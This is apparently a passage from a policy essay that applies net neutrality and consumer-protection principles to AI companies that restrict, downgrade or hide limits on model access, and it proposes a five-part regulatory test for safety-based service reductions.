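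1. Two servers send the same recording to the phone at the same time. The paths they use meet only once, inside the network of the customer's provider.
2. The software checks whether both streams are slower than disguised copies of the recording.
3. If they are, it looks for signs that both streams passed through the same bottleneck. For example, if the two together are no faster than one alone, they are probably sharing one limit.

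The team tried WeHeY on five US providers that openly slow video. WeHeY located the slowing in four of them, with 85 percent accuracy. It missed the fifth because that provider lets the first part of a video through at full speed.

Investigators of AI services would have the same problem. A user who gets poor answers through another company's app can't easily tell whether the model's developer, the cloud platform, a reseller or the app's maker is responsible. Investigators could narrow it down by sending the same requests through the developer's own service and through the app, but they would identify the responsible company much faster if a rule required each company to record any downgrade.

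Under European law, internet providers must state in the contract what speed they can realistically deliver. If a monitoring tool certified by the national regulator finds a large and regular shortfall, the customer can use the result to claim a remedy under national law. An equivalent rule for AI would let customers enforce a company's promise about which model answers them and how much computation it uses, without having to prove why the company fell short.

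### What AI laws require so far

Current AI laws mostly treat restricted access as a way to reduce risk rather than as something that might harm customers. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes how they can comply. The code's examples of safety measures include limiting access to vetted users and widening it gradually. A European company that gave a powerful model only to approved security firms could therefore cite the code in support.

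California's SB 53 focuses on disclosure. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and any developer that releases a new frontier model must state any general restrictions on its use. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise focuses on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

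These laws are aimed at catastrophic risk, so none of them is a net neutrality law for AI. A company that openly sends biology questions to a weaker model is doing something the EU code encourages. Hiding the downgrade is riskier for the company, because it could make its statements about safeguards misleading. Laws against deceptive advertising may matter more. Under the reasoning in the AT&T case, a company that advertised access to its best model but secretly delivered weaker answers would have broken its promise.

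Anthropic's hidden safeguard of June 2026 would have been a borderline case, since the company had mentioned it in a 319-page document. AT&T's settlement binds only AT&T, but it suggests that a regulator might not accept a disclosure so far from the claim it qualifies. If the FTC wouldn't let AT&T rely on a link beside the word "unlimited", it would have little reason to accept a passage in a document that most customers will never open.

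### When the government decides who gets access

Governments also restrict access themselves. Louise Marie Hurel describes two US measures from June 2026 in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary published that year by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense research group. The better known is the export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users.

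Ten days earlier, the White House had published an executive order that set up a voluntary preview. Developers would show certain models to the US government before releasing them or showing them to any other trusted partner. A classified threshold determines which models are covered, so outsiders can't check whether the government applies it consistently. The order provides for 30 days of access, and Hurel asks whether a security review needs that long or whether that was just the period the two sides could agree on.

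The preview was voluntary, but a company may not feel free to decline. Hurel argues that the export-control order, coming so soon afterwards, reminded developers that the government can also require what it has requested. A company that depends on government contracts, or is already in a dispute with the administration, has little bargaining power if it negotiates alone. Being a trusted partner can also be profitable, so a developer may welcome an arrangement that puts its competitors at a disadvantage.

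The EU has comparable powers but sets them out in a public law. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help. Hurel sees this public legal basis as the main difference between the two approaches. The RUSI commentary accepts that governments sometimes need early access but objects to criteria that outsiders cannot see. But even the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for independent evaluators without defining the term.

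Some secrecy is justified. A government that published exactly which abilities triggered a review could help a developer design a model that stayed just below the threshold, or tell attackers what to look for. But the government could keep the technical threshold secret and still publish who makes the decision, how long it may last and how a company can challenge it. Hurel suggests starting with minimum disclosure rules of this kind because formal standards take too long. She would also borrow established principles from computer security, such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time.

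The export-control order also shows how a sudden restriction can weaken its own purpose. Customers outside the US learned that they could lose a model overnight. Hurel expects this to push other countries to build their own models or rely on open ones, including Chinese models, over which the US government has far less control.

### Should AI companies be common carriers?

Regulators could respond to this discretion by requiring AI companies to serve everyone equally, as telephone companies do. The argument for this follows the FCC's 2015 reasoning about internet providers. Because a provider stands between its customers and other businesses, it has the means and the motive to hold back competitors or charge them unfair tolls. The FCC thought this justified rules even without proof that any provider dominated its market.

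A developer with a leading AI model is in a similar position. Other businesses build products on the model, and the developer can release competing products, keep the best version for itself or reduce a rival's service in the name of safety. A common-carrier duty would protect those businesses and give individual users some security against arbitrary bans.

The comparison is weaker on customer choice. Many US households have only one or two good internet providers and can't easily switch, whereas someone who dislikes one AI company can try another within minutes, unless the first company's model is well ahead of the rest.

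Current US law probably wouldn't support such a duty. It defines an information service as one that offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" and otherwise using information over a network. This definition fits an AI model even better than an internet connection. If the FCC can't treat internet providers as carriers, it would have an even harder time treating AI companies that way, so Congress would have to pass a new law.

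A law making AI service common carriage could also end the FTC's authority to act against deceptive claims about that service, unless Congress changed the agency's powers too. The FTC was able to pursue AT&T because mobile data didn't count as common carriage at the time.

A more basic objection is that a neutral company couldn't refuse dangerous requests. Network rules protect only lawful content, but a dangerous request can be lawful. The law generally forbids breaking into someone else's computer but not asking how to exploit a known flaw, so an AI company that had to fulfill every lawful request would have to write the exploit for anyone who asked. The European exception for security doesn't help much either, because it protects the network and its users' devices, not a stranger whom a customer later attacks.

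A full duty of neutrality would remove most of the safeguards that companies apply to dual-use requests, but a narrower duty could keep them. The European Union's net neutrality regulation cites a general principle of EU law that comparable situations should be treated alike and different ones differently, unless there is an objective reason not to. Under this principle, an AI company could refuse to write exploits for unverified users, but would have to apply the same standard to all of them. It couldn't reject a competitor's security team while approving a business partner's team with the same credentials and controls.

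This narrower duty would address most of the worry about unfair competition without forcing anyone to help an attacker. It would not stop a developer from using its own best model internally, which may be the biggest advantage. It also would not guarantee anyone access, since a company could comply by refusing everybody. A rule against unequal treatment therefore needs a second rule against restrictions broader than the danger requires.

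### A test for reduced AI service

The network rules suggest a five-part test that a regulator could apply whenever an AI company reduces service for safety reasons:

1. **Purpose.** The company states in advance which harm the limit is meant to prevent. A limit set for safety can't disappear when the customer pays more.
2. **Proportion.** The limit reduces the harm enough to justify its cost to innocent users, and no milder measure would work about as well. The company reviews it regularly and removes it when it no longer helps.
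3. **Notice.** Affected users learn at the time that they are getting reduced service, in what broad category, and how to appeal.
4. **Records.** The company logs each decision, including the category, the model that answered and the result of any appeal.
5. **Outside audit.** An independent examiner checks the records and tests the limit, then publishes the main findings.

The second part needs the most adjustment, because the FCC's "tight fit" requirement would be too strict for AI safety. The FCC condemned Comcast partly for interrupting people who weren't causing congestion, and almost no safety classifier would meet that standard. In the earlier example of one million users, about 99 percent of the people the classifier flagged were innocent.

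A regulator should therefore weigh how bad the harm is against how much each innocent person loses. Restricting 101 innocent people for each misuser is hard to defend if the misuser would send a few spam messages, but may be reasonable if one success could kill thousands. A short delay or a switch to a slightly weaker model can be proportionate when refusal isn't. A regulator can use the break-even calculation to make this comparison, as long as the company provides measured error rates instead of assurances.

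The records would also make audits much more effective. Unlike an ordinary outside tester, an auditor with the logs and access to the model could randomly sample flagged requests and run each one with and without the safeguard. A sample of 400 would estimate the share of flagged requests that were innocent to within about five percentage points. Anthropic's 30-day store of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic could supply the requests, though customers would reasonably want strict limits on who could read them.

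Random sampling can't show how much misuse a safeguard misses. In the example, one misuser remains among nearly 990,000 unflagged people, and an auditor would have to check about 940,000 of them to have a 95 percent chance of including that person. The auditor should instead hire experts to attack the safeguard, as AISI and private testers already do, and report how long they needed to get past it.

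Here is how the test would apply to some of the limits discussed so far:

| Limit | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Fable 5's visible fallback for cybersecurity | Passes on purpose and notice, but an auditor would need to check proportion |
| The hidden limit on AI research in June 2026 | Fails on notice |
| A weekly cap that customers can pay to exceed | Ordinary pricing, but fails if the company calls it a safety measure |
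| The US order against all foreign nationals | Fails on proportion, and on notice because it gave no specific reasons |
| A half-price slow tier that the customer chose | Outside the test |

The test should apply mainly to companies with the most capable models. In 2015, the FCC temporarily exempted internet providers with 100,000 or fewer subscribers from its stricter disclosure rules, because paperwork costs a small company proportionally more. For AI, capability would be a better threshold than size, since a small developer could release a dangerous model or own one that competitors depend on.

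Companies would also need room to act quickly. If testers discover that a model can be tricked into planning an attack on a power grid, the company should restrict it at once and explain later. The test could allow an emergency limit for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, after which the company would have to complete all five steps or lift the limit. Without a deadline, an emergency limit can easily become permanent, and users could not tell whether the emergency was over.
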